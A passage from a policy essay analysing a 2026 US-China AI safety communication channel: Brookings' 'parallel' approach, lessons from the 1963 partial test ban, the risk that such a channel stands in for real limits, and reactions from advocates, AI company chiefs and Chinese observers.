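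#### Restraint without reciprocity

Some researchers think the two countries could become more careful without a bargain. In July 2026 Brookings argued that the talks should be an exchange between technical experts rather than a negotiation. The experts would share how they test models and reduce risks, and each government would adopt whatever it found useful. Brookings calls this approach "parallel", a term it takes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Brookings would consider red lines and limits on releasing models only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust.

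That puts Brookings at odds with two analysts it cites. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants an agreement that would constrain Chinese AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could already define red lines on matters such as AI-assisted hacking and model theft. Brookings considers even Triolo's aim too ambitious for now.

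Each side probably has something to learn from the other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China has four years' experience of detailed AI regulation, including compulsory registration and testing of models, and says this hasn't dramatically slowed innovation there. An American official who feared that compulsory testing would cripple the industry could study what happened in China without trusting Beijing's intentions.

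The parallel approach avoids Kydd's problem, because neither government needs to judge what the other wants. But it can produce only precautions that a government would take whatever its rival did. Better testing may be one of these, though slowing down usually isn't, because a country that thinks it is in a race will want to know that the other side is slowing down too.

### How a channel could do harm

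A small agreement can take the place of a larger one. In 1963 the American military chiefs and many senators worried about the partial test ban, and Kennedy won their support partly by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, which a complete ban would have ended. The partial ban also removed the most visible reason to demand a complete one, since fallout from American and Soviet tests no longer got into people's food. Governments did not conclude a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never come into force.

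The public may also relax too soon, because people who think their leaders have dealt with a danger have less reason to press them about it. *From Activism to Apathy* is the historian Paul Boyer's study of American attitudes to nuclear weapons between 1963 and 1980, the years in which the Soviet missile force grew so quickly. The test ban wasn't the only reason people lost interest, since the Vietnam War took up much of the attention of those who might have protested.

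The immediate risk that a channel will replace a limit on AI seems small, because the United States did not appear to be about to adopt one. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). His government agreed to the channel the next day.

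The risk would grow after a serious accident. Suppose a model shut down hospitals in both countries and voters demanded limits on training. If the two governments had exchanged several useful messages during the emergency, they could say the system had worked and no further rules were needed. A channel might also encourage racing by making it feel safer, much as Chinese critics say encounter rules encourage American patrols by making them safer.

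When governments open the channel, they could reduce these risks by also setting a date to discuss limits on the most dangerous systems. Neither side would have to agree to anything, but officials would find it harder to claim that the channel was enough. If one side refused to hold the discussion, the other would learn something from the refusal.

### What people who want to slow AI have said

People who want AI to slow down have said little publicly about the channel itself, and most of their comments on US-China cooperation came before the agreement. When the plan for talks became public in May, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a significant step towards managing the risks of powerful AI (Rocco, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Welcomes U.S.-China AI Safety Talks*). *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner,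 asked for much more, urging Trump to secure a strong international agreement with Xi to end "reckless competition".

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American research organisation, wanted something in between. It noted that leading AI companies had talked about coordinated "pacing", which means slowing development when necessary without a formal pause. It thought important groups might ignore the idea until the American or Chinese government treated it as at least possible, and it called for a serious signal at the September talks. The two governments' announcements after the summit mention risks, benefits and incidents, but not pacing.

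Two days before those announcements, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a sequence of steps to the UN Security Council. As Roytburg describes it, countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts between themselves and have announced nothing on verification. Amodei's order is more demanding, but governments would already have some way to check the sender's claims when an alert arrived.

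At the same meeting Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for fast, shared incident reporting and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Anthropic had announced a precautionary slowdown earlier that month, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A company that slows down loses money and perhaps its lead, so a slowdown could be a costly signal in Kydd's sense. But Beijing can't easily check what an American laboratory is doing, and a company's slowdown is weak evidence of what Washington wants.

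It may also be directed at the wrong competitor. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that American companies often blame China for the race when the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. If that is right, a better relationship with Beijing would remove an excuse for racing but not its main cause. Even small agreements between the companies are difficult. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, report that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

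Analysts told ABC News after the summit that modest steps might lead to deeper diplomatic ties but that substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

Advocates of a halt have looked for encouragement in statements by Chinese experts and institutions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such statements, including a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction. These warnings may well be sincere, and they show that the idea is respectable in China. But they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would give up, because Beijing loses little by letting experts speak.

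Some Chinese observers apply the same test to Washington. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports the view that if the United States were truly worried about frontier AI, it would first strengthen its domestic governance instead of racing ahead. Kimmel mentions a recent article in Chinese state media that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. A law that held back American laboratories would answer that suspicion much better than another statement about shared risks, because the United States would be giving something up, and Beijing could read the text and watch whether the companies obeyed.
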